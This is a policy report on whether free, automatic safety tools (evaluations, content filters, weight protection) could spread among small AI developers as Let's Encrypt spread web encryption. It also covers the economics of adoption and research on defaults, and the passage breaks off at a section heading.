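# Making safety measures free and automatic for smaller AI developers

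## Smaller AI developers, their safety measures and what stands in the way

Smaller AI developers are the start-ups, small labs, research groups and hobbyists that train, adapt or deploy AI models without a dedicated safety team. The largest AI companies employ people to test models for dangerous behaviour, block harmful requests and guard the model files against theft. A two-person company that adapts a downloaded model has no such staff. Most AI development teams lack dedicated safety expertise, according to *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025), and many organisations may have none at all.

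There are many of these developers. Hugging Face, whose website hosts models for anyone to download, reached 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026). Many of those models are adapted from other developers' models. In a later report quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family, with 180 to 210 more added each day in the first seven months of 2026. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that independent developers accounted for 17% of downloads before 2022 and 39% in 2025.

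About half of the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads each, while the 200 most popular account for 49.6% of all downloads. A safety measure could therefore reach most small developers and still affect only a small share of the models' use.

Free certificates with automatic renewal, chiefly from the non-profit Let's Encrypt, helped to bring encryption to most of the web, including small sites. Whether AI safety measures can spread the same way depends on what holds small developers back. Making the measures free and automatic should be enough if the obstacles are cost and effort, but if something else is in the way, adoption will stall well short of the target.

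### Evaluations, content filters and secure weight storage

A safety evaluation, or eval, is a structured test of whether a model does or enables something harmful. HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, is a typical one. The developer sends each request to the model, and a grader (usually another model) counts how often the model complies.

A content filter is a classifier that checks a model's inputs or outputs and blocks or flags harmful material. Llama Guard 3 1B, a small filter from Meta, sorts text into 13 categories of harm, including violent crime and self-harm. An application runs each user's message through the filter before sending it to the main model, and can also check the model's answer before showing it to the user. If the filter labels either one unsafe, the application shows a refusal. Filtering adds some delay to every message and occasionally causes the application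 to refuse something harmless.

Secure weight storage protects the model itself. Weights are the numbers learned in training that make up the model, and anyone with access to the files can copy them. A thief who does so has the model permanently, without its owner's filters. A small lab might keep its weights encrypted in a private cloud folder that only two staff accounts can open, each with a physical security key, and log every download.

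### Four kinds of small developer

Which of these measures a developer can apply depends on what the developer controls.

| Developer | Controls | Evaluations | Content filters | Weight storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up calling a large lab's model | Its prompts and its application | Can test the finished application | Usually gets the lab's filters; can add its own | Nothing to store; the lab holds the weights |
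| Team fine-tuning an open-weight model | Its changes to the weights, and its application | Can test before and after the changes | Has to add its own if it runs the model itself | Can protect its own version; the original is public |
| Small lab training its own model | Data, training, weights and release | Can test throughout training | Can filter training data as well as messages | Can protect everything until it publishes |
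| Hobbyist | A copy on a home computer or rented machine | Can run public tests, hardware permitting | Can add or remove them at will | Little to keep secret if the model is public |

The start-up in the top row reaches the large lab's model through an API, an interface that lets one program call another over the internet. This gives it some protection without any work of its own. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) notes that most closed models served this way come with filters or similar mechanisms. But the lab has tested its model, not the start-up's product, which may give the model medical records or let it send emails.

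A team that fine-tunes an open-weight model is more exposed. Anyone can download, run and change the weights of such a model, but fine-tuning, which means training it further on new examples, can weaken the refusals that the original developer put in. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) tested public derivatives of two small models against the official versions. On the safety tests, those in Meta's Llama family scored 4.9 percentage points lower on average, while those in the Qwen family showed no average drop. However, one of the eight models behind the Llama figure was Meta's own base model from before instruction and safety training. Without it, the average loss is about 3 points.

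The spread matters more than the average. One Llama derivative gained 6 points, while another lost 14 even though its developer had trained it on a dataset made for content safety. Such a developer has good reason to think the model has become safer, and would find out otherwise only by evaluating it.

Few small developers report taking safety measures. In January 2026, Han and Takahashi collected 2,688 derivatives of four small base models and searched their model cards, the public pages where developers describe their models, for words related to fine-tuning or safety. A language model then read the 1,298 cards that matched. Only 147 of those, about one in nine, documented any safety intent or measure, and some such notes describe deliberately removing refusals. Developers may have tested their models without saying so on the cards. Safety information appears more often on the cards of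 popular models. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found safety-specific fields on the cards of 376 of the 500 most-downloaded models, but many of those fields contain only a general warning that the model may produce harmful content and describe no test method.

A small lab that trains its own model has the widest choice of safety measures but inherits none from an existing model. It also usually falls below the size thresholds in AI law. Hobbyists often do the same technical work as a fine-tuning team, but they have no employer, customer or contract, so hardly anyone could ask them for a test result.

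### Free, easy, default and required

Proposals to "lower the barriers" to safety often treat four different changes as one. Making a content filter free removes its price. Meta lets anyone download Llama Guard, but a developer still has to hear of it, pick a version, install it and pay for the computing it uses. Making a filter easy to use reduces friction, which is the time, skill and attention it takes, apart from its price. A filter that can be added with one line of code is easy to use, but it does nothing until the developer writes that line.

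A default is the setting that applies when a developer chooses nothing. A host (a company or site through which developers store, share or run models) could make the filter a default by running it on every new application unless the developer turns it off. If the filter is required, developers can't turn it off. A requirement needs a gatekeeper, such as a host, a large customer or a regulator, that can refuse or mark down developers who lack the filter.

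Automatic measures can fall into any of these categories. Software sets them up and maintains them without any action by the developer, except that the developer may have to switch one on once if a host hasn't already done so. Automatic upkeep is a large part of their appeal, since a filter written for last year's attacks becomes less useful as attacks change.

A host can run safety checks without customers having to know that such checks exist, as OpenAI's fine-tuning service does. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned through the service on ordinary instruction data became somewhat safer on average, while open models fine-tuned on the same kind of data became more harmful. The service's log listed a safety evaluation among its steps. That evaluation may not account for the whole difference, because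 OpenAI does not disclose what else it does during fine-tuning, and the measurements varied a lot from run to run.

Friction also determines which developers can take a safety measure at all. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers who work with generative AI, distinguishes practices such as audits and red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its failures), which need specialised teams, training and tools, from small steps that one person can take alone, such as protecting sensitive data. Most small developers can manage only the small steps. For them, an evaluation is easy only if one person can finish it alongside other work.

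### What developers say holds them back

Direct testimony from small developers is scarce, and the sources that people cite most often overlap. One is the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety, a meeting of more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists that Mozilla and Columbia University held in San Francisco in November 2024. François and colleagues, who wrote up its proceedings, list three difficulties for developers who deploy open models:

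- Safety tools duplicate one another and often do not work together, which adds development time and therefore cost.
- New uses and risks appear so fast that developers struggle to keep their tools up to date.
- Laws on matters such as copyright and child sexual abuse material can demand technical controls of their own.

Tool duplication weighs most on users of open models, because they have to assemble what an API customer finds built in.

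Part of that list comes from a survey by Spisak, Greco and colleagues for the AI Alliance, an association of more than 140 companies, universities and non-profits. They asked member organisations about the state of safety work in 2024 and received 110 responses. About half came from large enterprises, which make up only 19% of the membership. Start-ups make up 35% but supplied a much smaller share of the responses, so the survey is a poor, self-selected sample of small developers. Respondents rated the importance of safety at about 8 out of 10. Their top request was for better evaluations, because they did not trust the existing benchmarks (standard test sets with a score), followed by automated red-teaming and better filters.

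That complaint is about quality, so a lower price does not answer it, and the doubt persists. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a set of five interviews with people who build safety benchmarks, describes a gap between the authority benchmarks have and their usefulness for judging deployed systems. If the builders have doubts, small developers could quickly adopt a free and automatic benchmark and still learn little from it.

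Hugging Face's Yacine Jernite comes closest to speaking for small developers specifically. Jernite writes in *Safety Tooling needs Open Tech* that they often lack the resources to build safety tools, find that ready-made ones do not suit their needs, and sometimes cannot get access to them at all. The piece marked the launch of ROOST, which publishes free safety tools, so it is partly an argument for that project. Jernite and Joe Spisak of the AI Alliance survey both contributed to the Convening proceedings, so agreement among the three sources is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

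*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI in companies. Start-ups had more trouble than large firms finding organisational support for responsible AI work, because the pressure to survive left little room for it, even where staff thought it important. More than 120 of the studies also reported a lack of expertise, which sometimes led people to misuse the tools they had. Some practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked the ones that made their model look fair. Easier tools would save these practitioners time, but could also lead them to wrong conclusions sooner.

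Hobbyists are the least studied group. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) discuss them in *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, a position paper by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the child-safety organisation Thorn. They did not survey hobbyists, but they argue that safety efforts typically target companies, while people who build on a model downstream "may lack the resources, incentives, or oversight" to keep its original safeguards. Of these three obstacles, free tools remove only the lack of resources. Poor documentation is not limited to hobbyists. Of the 14 widely used image and video generators the researchers checked, only OpenAI's two Sora models had public documents that reported testing for child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

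Child safety measures also face barriers other than price and effort. In the United States, it is illegal to generate child sexual abuse material on purpose, even to test a model, so developers cannot legally check whether a model will produce it by asking it to. Developers also need permission to use filters that match images against databases of known abuse material, and hobbyists may find that permission hard to get.

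François and colleagues write that regulation can enforce standards across an industry, and that reducing the barriers to technical safety measures "can be another powerful lever". Respondents to the AI Alliance survey cared about safety for legal reasons first, then regulatory ones, then customer satisfaction. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners thought four things would win more support for safety work in their companies: less effort, long-term profit and reputation, demand from users, and regulation. Free and automatic measures only reduce effort, but that may be enough for a start-up whose customers already ask about safety. A hobbyist has no customers and seldom hears from a regulator, so effort is almost the only one of the four that anyone else can change.

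## How free, automatic certificates spread web encryption

In 2015, 30 to 45% of the pages people opened in Google's Chrome browser loaded over an encrypted connection. By about 2020 the share was 95 to 99%, as Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025) report in *HTTPS by default*. Netscape had introduced the technology in the 1990s for payments and logins, but most small sites went without it because it cost money, took specialist knowledge and needed attention every year. Small AI developers describe similar obstacles.

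### Certificates before 2015

HTTP is the protocol a browser uses to fetch a web page, and HTTPS is its encrypted form. Anyone between the browser and the site, such as the owner of a café's wifi, an internet provider or a government, can read and change a page sent over plain HTTP. Some internet providers have inserted advertisements into other people's pages this way. HTTPS scrambles the traffic so that outsiders can't read it or alter it unnoticed.

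Encryption doesn't protect visitors if their browser has connected to an impostor, so an HTTPS site also needs a certificate. A certificate is a small file that ties a domain name, such as example.org, to the site's cryptographic key. A certificate authority, an organisation whose signatures browsers accept, signs the file after checking that the applicant controls the domain. The browser checks the signature, the name and the expiry date, and warns the visitor if any check fails.

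Visitors get all this without doing anything, but site owners had to buy and install a certificate. Aas, Barnes and colleagues describe the process in *Let's Encrypt*, their 2019 paper on the free service of that name, which they built. In 2015 the five largest certificate authorities charged an average of $178 a year for a single-domain certificate, from $69 at GoDaddy to $399 at Symantec. The owner had to choose a product, generate a key with an obscure command, send a signing request, prove control of the domain by hand, wait (sometimes for days) and then reconfigure the server. Installation alone often took over an hour.

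Many owners copied the commands from a tutorial without understanding them. A 2013 study that Aas and colleagues cite found that only 45% of certificates were correctly configured and about 13% were set up so badly that some visitors could not reach the site. Certificates expired after a year or so and the owner had to start again, but owners let about 20% of them lapse.

The price of a certificate was only part of the burden. In a master's thesis, *How to bring HTTPS to the masses?*, Aertsen (2016) split a hosting company's costs into buying certificates, deploying them (at the start and at each renewal) and coping with complexity. Complexity meant training staff and the risk that a customer's site would go down because somebody forgot a renewal. A free certificate that people still had to install and renew by hand would have removed only the purchase price.

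### How the automated protocol works

Let's Encrypt is a free, fully automated certificate authority. It grew out of two projects, one at Mozilla and one shared by the University of Michigan and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. The projects merged in 2013 under a new non-profit, the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), and the service opened to everyone on December 3, 2015.

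It runs on a protocol called ACME, short for Automated Certificate Management Environment. A program called an ACME client sits on the website's server and deals with the authority's computers. The best-known client is the EFF's Certbot. A typical exchange goes like this:

1. The client registers with the authority and sends a request listing the domain names it wants covered.
2. The authority replies with a random string of characters. The client puts the string in a file at a fixed address on the website, and the authority tries to fetch it. If the file is there, whoever made the request controls the site. The client can also place the string in the domain's DNS records, the public directory entries that tell browsers where to find a site.
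3. The client sends the key that the site will use, and the authority signs and returns a certificate. No employee looks at the request, and none can override the result.
4. Certbot edits the web server's configuration to use the certificate, tests the result and undoes its changes if a test fails.
5. Before the certificate expires, the client asks for a new one. ACME has no separate procedure for renewal, so the client simply repeats the request.

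Certbot's developers found the fourth step among the hardest. Neither of the two main web server programs, Apache and Nginx, gave other software a proper way to change its settings, so Certbot has to read and rewrite configuration files meant for people to edit.

An attacker would target the second step, the proof of control. In early 2018 a security researcher, Franz Rosén, showed that one of the original methods of proof was unsafe on many shared servers, and Let's Encrypt switched it off. An attacker who can divert internet traffic could still fool a check run from a single location, so Let's Encrypt now repeats each check from several locations. Newsroom America's *Let's Encrypt to Cut Certificate Lifetimes to 64 Days From February 2027* (2026) describes a planned increase from five locations to seven.

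Automation also spreads mistakes widely. In January 2022, a technical error in the validation process forced Let's Encrypt to revoke about two million certificates, according to ISRG's annual report (2025). In response, the developers extended ACME so that the certificate authority can tell clients to renew early and sites can stay up during the next mass replacement.

### Short lifetimes and the link between free and automatic

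Let's Encrypt made its certificates expire after 90 days, at a time when one year or more was normal. This meant more work for anyone renewing by hand. Aas and colleagues explain that few people would want to renew every quarter, so the short term pushed them to automate, but it was still long enough for those who could not automate to renew by hand. A short term also limits how long a thief can use a stolen key.

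Among the top million sites in January 2019, 2.2% of those using Let's Encrypt certificates were serving an expired one, compared with 3.9% of all HTTPS sites, even though Let's Encrypt certificates expired at least four times as often.

The rest of the industry has since moved toward shorter certificate terms too, and by 2029 no publicly trusted authority may issue a certificate for longer than 47 days. Let's Encrypt will cut its default term to 64 days on February 10, 2027 and to 45 days a year later. It stopped sending reminder emails in 2025 because more of its users had automated their renewals.

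Short lifetimes would have been only an annoyance if each renewal had cost money. Aas and colleagues argue that making certificates free and making them automatic depended on each other. An authority that gives away millions of certificates can't pay people to check them, so it has to automate. Automation is also much less useful if every certificate requires a payment. A hosting company with millions of small customers could hardly have bought a certificate for each one, and even the owner of a single site would have had to worry that an expired credit card would make a renewal fail.

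According to Aertsen, the combination removed the purchase price, the repeated work of renewal and most of the risk of forgetting to renew. Users still had to learn the system, set it up and do the lighter work of keeping the client software up to date.

### Who adopted it, and through whom

By January 2019, Let's Encrypt had issued 538 million certificates for 223 million domain names, and it had more currently valid certificates than all other certificate authorities combined. The share of Chrome page loads that were encrypted had roughly doubled since Let's Encrypt launched, to between 72% and 95% depending on the device.

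Most of the sites using Let's Encrypt were small. Among sites with HTTPS, it served 5% of the 1,000 most popular, 20% of the top 100,000 and 35% of the top million. Across all the live domains the researchers could find, it served 58%. But its certificates secured only 3.6% of the new connections made by users of Firefox's test version. Downloads of AI models are similarly concentrated among the most popular models.

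Most owners of these small sites never dealt with ACME. About half of all domains with a Let's Encrypt certificate got it through a single plugin for cPanel, a control panel that hosting companies give their customers. Certbot ran on half of the machines that requested certificates, but those machines covered only 11% of the domains. The company that owns the budget hosts Bluehost and HostGator accounted for 27% of the publicly reachable names.

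Aertsen found that hosting companies drove 68% of Let's Encrypt's growth in its first year, and that three companies covered 47% of the domains. Aertsen predicted that if control panels made certificates a default, using Let's Encrypt could become a "non-conscious decision" for hosts.

Defaults explain only part of Let's Encrypt's spread. The largest providers that automatically give every customer a certificate accounted for only 34% of the domain names in Let's Encrypt certificates. Many of the rest were hosted by cloud companies such as Amazon, where customers had chosen Let's Encrypt themselves.

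Results were worse when people had to act for themselves. Manousis, Ragsdale and colleagues (2016), in *Shedding Light on the Adoption of Let's Encrypt*, checked the domains that obtained certificates in the first months. Only about half were using them, so a count of certificates issued would have overstated adoption by a factor of about two. 15% of domains did not renew, and some owners seem to have requested a free certificate out of curiosity.

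The Caddy web server obtains and renews certificates automatically, and nearly all sites that run on it use HTTPS. Apache, another web server, offers a similar function as an add-on module, but in 2019 hardly any Apache users turned it on, even though they could get the same free certificates. People who choose Caddy may already care more about encryption, which probably explains some of the difference.

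### What it cost to run

ISRG spent about $3.0 million in 2018, two-thirds of it on staff, and had 13 full-time employees the following spring. Let's Encrypt reached its 100 millionth certificate in June 2017, according to ISRG's *10 years*, and had issued 538 million by late January 2019. That is about 280 million certificates a year, so each cost roughly one cent at 2018 spending.

A site needs several certificates a year, so the cost per site is more informative than the cost per certificate. In January 2019, about 155 million domain names had a valid Let's Encrypt certificate, so the service cost two cents per name per year. Both figures leave out donated services and hosting, which ISRG would otherwise have had to buy.

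Most of the spending was fixed, and the budget stayed fairly stable while the number of certificates issued grew enormously. But it still needed funding every year, and a funder who wants to copy the model should expect the same. Corporate sponsors paid 83% of the budget in 2018. In the first ten months of 2025, sponsorship supplied 40% of ISRG's income, grants 24% and contributions 23%.

The number of websites using Let's Encrypt rose from 492 million to 762 million during 2025, and ISRG's staff list has only 25 names for all its projects. Let's Encrypt's *How We Built a Data Warehouse Using ClickHouse* (2026) says the service issues six to ten million certificates a day. In November 2026, Newsroom America's *Let's Encrypt Wins €1M for Post-Quantum Certificates as It Marks 12 Years* (2026) put the number of websites at over 750 million, which suggests that growth has slowed sharply since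 2025.

The 2025 jump hardly shows in the encrypted share of page loads, because that share had already levelled off. The measured share also depends on who measures it. Willison (2025) quotes Let's Encrypt's statistics, in which Firefox traffic over HTTPS rose from 39% in early 2016 to about 80%, well below Chrome's figure.

### Did free certificates cause the rise?

Site owners had other reasons to adopt HTTPS in the same years. Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 had made mass surveillance a public issue. In August 2014 Google announced that its search engine would rank HTTPS sites slightly higher. Browsers began to withhold some features from plain HTTP pages. Chrome, for example, stopped giving them the visitor's location in April 2016. In January 2017 Chrome began to label HTTP pages "Not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 it extended the label to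 all HTTP pages.

Aas and colleagues credit Let's Encrypt with significant growth in HTTPS. They built the service, however, and they had no comparison group of similar sites without access to it. Their data does allow a rough check on timing. They followed about 141,000 sites that ranked in the top million at each of five dates:

| Date | Sites without HTTPS | Sites using Let's Encrypt | Pressures and events |
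|---|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | 62,142 | – | Search ranking already favours HTTPS |
| January 2016 | 56,280 | 330 | Let's Encrypt has been open for a month |
| February 2017 | 48,511 | 8,199 | Chrome has just begun to label password and card pages |
| January 2018 | 30,115 | 18,326 | Chrome extended the label to more pages in October 2017 |
| January 2019 | 20,362 | 30,229 | Chrome has labelled all HTTP pages since July 2018 |

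The number of sites without HTTPS fell by almost 6,000 before Let's Encrypt had made any real difference. It then fell by about 600 a month through 2016, when certificates were already free. After the first Chrome labels, the pace rose to almost 1,700 a month, then slowed to about 800 a month in 2018. The faster pace looks like an effect of browser pressure, but some of it may be a delayed effect of free certificates, because hosts and software makers were still building Let's Encrypt into their products during 2016. The data cover only five dates, which is too few to separate the two effects.

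These are also popular sites, which were the least likely to need help. Of the sites that stayed in the top million from 2015 to 2019 and ended up with Let's Encrypt, 75% had previously had HTTPS from another authority. Switching saved them money and effort but added no encryption. The free service mattered most to small sites, which had the least money and skill. Manousis and colleagues cite an early count by J.C. Jones, who had helped to build Let's Encrypt, in which 90.4% of the domains using it had never had a certificate before.

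Free certificates alone had not been enough to make web encryption widespread. StartCom, a commercial certificate authority, began offering them for non-commercial sites in 2011, but most page loads were still unencrypted in 2015. Site owners had to do the manual work themselves, and StartCom charged them to revoke a certificate. This fee became a serious problem in 2014, when a software flaw called Heartbleed exposed many sites' keys and forced their owners to replace them.

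DANE, a technical standard from 2012, let site owners publish their keys in the DNS without buying anything from a certificate authority. Almost nobody used it, because it couldn't help any site until browsers supported it, and browser makers had no reason to add support while no sites used it.

Let's Encrypt issued ordinary certificates, but a new authority can wait years before most devices recognise its signature. ISRG, which runs Let's Encrypt, therefore made an agreement in October 2014 for IdenTrust, an established authority, to vouch for Let's Encrypt with its own signature. As a result, nearly every existing browser accepted the certificates from the first day.

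Web encryption probably needed both outside pressure and free, automatic certificates to spread. Browser labels and search ranking gave site owners and hosts a reason to encrypt, and the certificates made it affordable and easy enough for small sites. The pressure also depended on the certificates, since Google could hardly have labelled every HTTP page in 2018 if most owners still had to spend $178 a year and an hour's work to get one. ISRG's own annual report similarly claims a leading role in the change but not all the credit. This suggests that a free AI safety tool may not spread by itself if nobody downstream asks for it.

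### Why adoption stopped at 95 to 99%

The encrypted share of Chrome page loads has barely changed since about 2020, although certificates have stayed free and the tools have improved. Thompson and colleagues, who work on Chrome's security, looked at the remaining unencrypted page loads and found two quite different groups.

The larger one consists of private addresses, such as 192.168.0.1, where people configure a home router. Millions of networks use the same address, so no one owns it and no authority can check who controls it. Free certificates therefore aren't available for these sites. Excluding them, the encrypted share rises from 84% to nearly 97% on Linux computers, from 95% to 98% on Windows and to over 99% on Macs and Android phones.

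The remaining public sites could get a certificate easily, but lower cost doesn't help when a site's owner hasn't noticed the problem. Google contacted the companies responsible for the most unencrypted visits and found that many had never paid attention to the change, though it was not especially hard. Many used HTTP only to redirect visitors to an HTTPS page, and the redirect was instant, so visitors never saw it.

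Google decided to make its warning about HTTP pages noticeable. Since 2022, Chrome users had been able to turn on a setting that asks whether to continue before loading an HTTP page. In October 2025, Thompson and colleagues announced that this setting would become the default for public sites a year later. On October 21, 2026, DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that it was now the default for all users. They write that the old label was too weak because people overlook it, it never appears during a quick redirect, and it comes only after the browser has sent data over the unencrypted connection.

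Chrome's new prompt is designed to interrupt users rarely. *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that it appears on a user's first visit to a site and again only if the user has been away for at least two weeks. Private addresses are exempt because their owners have no practical remedy. In early data, nearly 95% of desktop users saw no warning in a given week, and fewer than 1% saw three or more. Google could make the prompt a default because almost every public site already used encryption. In 2015, when most page loads were still unencrypted, the prompt would have appeared far more often, and people might well have learned to click through it.

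It is too early to know whether the prompt will move the last public sites. Google is also using browser warnings to push the next upgrade. According to its *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), from March 15, 2027 Chrome will show a full-page warning on sites whose certificates depend on an authority that uses a certain older type of key. Owners will need replacement certificates by then. *How EFF and Certbot Are Working to Protect Websites* (Portnoy and Warren, 2026) describes the work to get Certbot ready for recent encryption news on behalf of nearly 50 million domains. Each owner would once have had to do this work alone.

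### A valid certificate on a dishonest site

Criminals can get free certificates too. By some measures, more than half of phishing sites, which imitate a bank or shop to steal passwords, were using HTTPS by 2019, and many had certificates from Let's Encrypt. The checks had worked as designed, because a certificate confirms only that its holder controls the domain, and someone who registers a misspelled version of a bank's domain does control it. HTTPS stops outsiders from reading or altering what the victim sends, but the criminals running the site still receive it.

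Manousis and colleagues recommended that Let's Encrypt screen applications for signs of malice, such as domain names that closely resemble famous ones. Let's Encrypt checked applicants against Google's list of dangerous sites for a time, then stopped. Aas and colleagues argue that a certificate authority can't see what a site contains, and that the contents can change long before the certificate expires. They add that its only penalty is to cut off the whole domain, so one malicious advertisement could take down a major news site. They would leave the task to browsers and search engines, which can examine individual pages.

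Visitors could mistake the padlock for a seal of approval. Once HTTPS was common, browser makers could reduce that risk by marking the sites that lacked it and making the padlock less prominent on those that had it. A badge for AI models that have passed a safety test would carry the same risk. Even if the test were sound and the badge accurate, users could easily read the badge as a promise about things the test never covered.

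### Five properties that made certificates easy to spread

Let's Encrypt's founders had a sound strategy and a product that suited it. Five properties of that product explain much of their success, and AI safety measures share those properties only in part.

1. A machine can check a certificate. The random string is on the site or it isn't, and the browser needs no judgement to verify a signature. Deciding whether a model's answer is harmful takes a grader, which may be wrong.

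2. Each additional certificate costs almost nothing, about a cent in 2018. A safety evaluation uses computing time on every run, and a developer who changes the model has to run it again.

3. Certificates work with existing software. Let's Encrypt needed no new browser, and cPanel could add certificates to sites whose owners changed nothing. Developers who use open models complain that their safety tools often don't work together.

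4. Encryption barely slows the product. People long believed that it did, and Aertsen lists this among the old reasons for delay, but better software and faster processors had settled the matter by 2016. Content filters still add some delay.

5. Users can see when HTTPS is missing, because the browser tells them. This gave site owners a reason to care even if they had no interest in security. Someone who chats with a small company's AI assistant has no comparable sign of whether it has a filter, whether anyone tested the model or how the company stores the weights.

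## Finding out which barrier holds a developer back

Free, automatic certificates removed nearly all the barriers to encrypting a website. A free, automatic content filter would still leave a small AI developer with delays and mistaken refusals. Funders and hosts therefore need to know which barrier is stopping a developer before they pay to reduce one.

### The adoption condition

A developer who weighs costs against benefits will adopt a safety measure when:

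**benefit to the developer > fee + (hours × wage) + product loss**

The benefit is what the developer gains from the measure over, say, a year, such as a contract that requires it or a smaller risk of a lawsuit. It excludes the harm to other people that the measure prevents, although that is usually why others want developers to adopt it. The wage is the value of an hour of the developer's time, even if nobody pays for it. The product loss is the value the developer loses because the measure makes the product slower or over-cautious.

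Take an invented start-up that is considering a content filter. The filter would bring the start-up $600 a year in benefit. It costs $200, takes 20 hours of work at $75 an hour, and drives away business worth $1,000. Suppose a funder now removes one cost after another:

| Situation | Fee | Work | Product loss | Total cost | Does the start-up adopt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $200 | $1,500 | $1,000 | $2,700 | No |
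| The filter becomes free | $0 | $1,500 | $1,000 | $2,500 | No |
| The work also falls to one hour | $0 | $75 | $1,000 | $1,075 | No |
| The product loss also halves | $0 | $75 | $500 | $575 | Yes |

The start-up adopts the filter only if all three changes are made, and then with just $25 to spare. If the filter took one hour and lost half as much business but still cost $200, for example, the total would be $775, which is still too high. A funder who tested each change in a separate pilot would see no adoption in any of them, and might wrongly conclude that developers don't care about safety.

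Work is the largest cost at the start. But even if the funder eliminated both the work and the fee, the start-up would still lose $1,000 of business for a benefit of $600. It needs a better filter or a bigger benefit. If a customer offered a contract worth $2,200 in profit on the condition that the start-up had the filter, the benefit would rise to $2,800 and the start-up would install the filter at full price.

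Developers rarely do this calculation, and they would have to guess most of the numbers. Some have never heard of the measure, so its price makes no difference to them. The condition still helps with planning because it shows which costs a project would not reduce.

### What a default changes

Now suppose the start-up's host switches the filter on for every customer at no charge, as some cloud hosts do. The start-up has nothing to install, but it still loses $1,000 of business. Switching the filter off would recover the $1,000 and give up the $600 benefit, a net gain of $400. The start-up will do that if it takes an hour ($75), but not if the host requires an approval process that takes six hours ($450).

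If getting approval to turn the filter off takes more than five hours and 20 minutes, the start-up will leave it on and be $400 a year worse off. That makes sense for society only if the filter prevents at least that much harm to other people. The start-up may also move to another host if that is quicker than getting approval. Halving the product loss avoids this conflict because the filter is then worth $100 a year to the start-up, which will keep it on even if one click would turn it off.

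Among developers who weigh the gains and losses, a default changes the outcome only for those who are close to indifferent. Suppose switching the filter on or off takes an hour of work, worth $75. A developer who gains more than $75 from the filter would have switched it on anyway, and one who loses more than $75 will switch it off. Everyone in between keeps the default. So do developers who never think about the setting, and research outside AI suggests that this group can be large.

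### How strong defaults are outside AI

The best-known estimate comes from Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*. They combined 58 datasets, covering 73,675 people, that compared opt-out choices with opt-in ones. Making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average. For yes-or-no choices, the increase was about 27 percentage points.

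That average would be an excellent result for an AI safety measure, but the effect varied between datasets. Defaults had a clear positive effect in 46 datasets, no significant effect in ten and a negative effect in two. They worked better for consumer choices than for environmental ones, and better when people took the default as a recommendation or as the normal state of affairs. A host may therefore keep more developers using a filter by explaining why it recommends the filter than by just hiding the setting that turns it off.

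Some researchers doubt that such averages mean much. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) re-analysed a larger collection of studies on nudges, which change how a choice is set up without forbidding anything or altering the incentives much. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish successes reduced the average effect from 0.43 standard deviations to 0.04. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, including defaults, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12, and the evidence was inconclusive on whether any average effect remained.

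Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) disputes the correction. The method assumes that true effects spread evenly around their average, so it infers many unpublished studies in which nudges backfired, and these may not exist. Even with the correction, the effects vary so widely that many individual nudges probably work. The statistics blog Data Colada argues that an average over such different studies is meaningless with or without the correction. A host can therefore learn more from a few cases that resemble its own than from any of these averages.

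Reminders and better-written letters have much smaller effects than published studies of defaults suggest. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) covers every suitable trial run by two units that apply behavioural science in US government, a total of 126 randomised trials involving more than 23 million people. Most tested a letter or an email. On average, the nudges raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points, from a base of about 17%. Similar trials in academic journals reported an average increase of 8.7 points. The version published in 2022 attributes about 70% of the gap to selective publication.

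The 1.4-point figure is little evidence about defaults, because DellaVigna and Linos left out the one trial that changed a default, which government agencies can seldom do. The figure is a reasonable forecast for a funder who plans to email small developers about a free evaluation tool. When DellaVigna and Linos asked people to predict the result, the median guess was 4 points, so such a funder may well expect too much.

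Automatic pension saving shows what can happen to a default over several years. In the United States, many employers enrol new staff in a savings plan unless they opt out, and some also raise contributions every year. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) studied nine firms that introduced one or both policies between 2005 and 2011. It compared 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before.

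Extrapolating from the first year, as early research did, would suggest that the policies raised saving by 2.6% of income. Choi and colleagues put the lasting effect at 0.6%, and they give four reasons for the difference:

- Employees without the default caught up. Many chose to save more on their own after a year or two.
- Employees opted out of the increases. In a larger sample of 21 firms, 43% accepted the first annual increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. Early research had suggested about 85%.
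- Many people left their jobs early and so forfeited part of their employer's contributions.
- People who left withdrew much of what they had saved, about 42% of all balances.

Each of these has a likely counterpart among AI developers. Some developers who get a filter by default would have added one later anyway, so a count of active filters overstates what the default achieved. A host that tightens its filter every few months gives developers a new reason to turn it off each time. A developer who moves a model to another host leaves the first host's filter behind, much as an employee who changes jobs starts again at the lowest savings rate.

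Acceptance doesn't always decline. At the pension manager Vanguard, about 60% of employees accepted the increase in each of the first three years. Choi and colleagues suggest that employees in their own sample may have noticed each increase more.

Attention seems to matter elsewhere too. *The Limits of Defaults* describes four experiments in which defaults had the most influence on people who decided quickly and little or none on people who took longer. A hobbyist who sets up a model in an evening may never open the safety settings, whereas a start-up whose customers complain every week about refusals will think about them at length. Defaults are probably weakest for developers whose products suffer most from safety measures, since they have the most reason to think the settings through.

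### Why people turn down free offers

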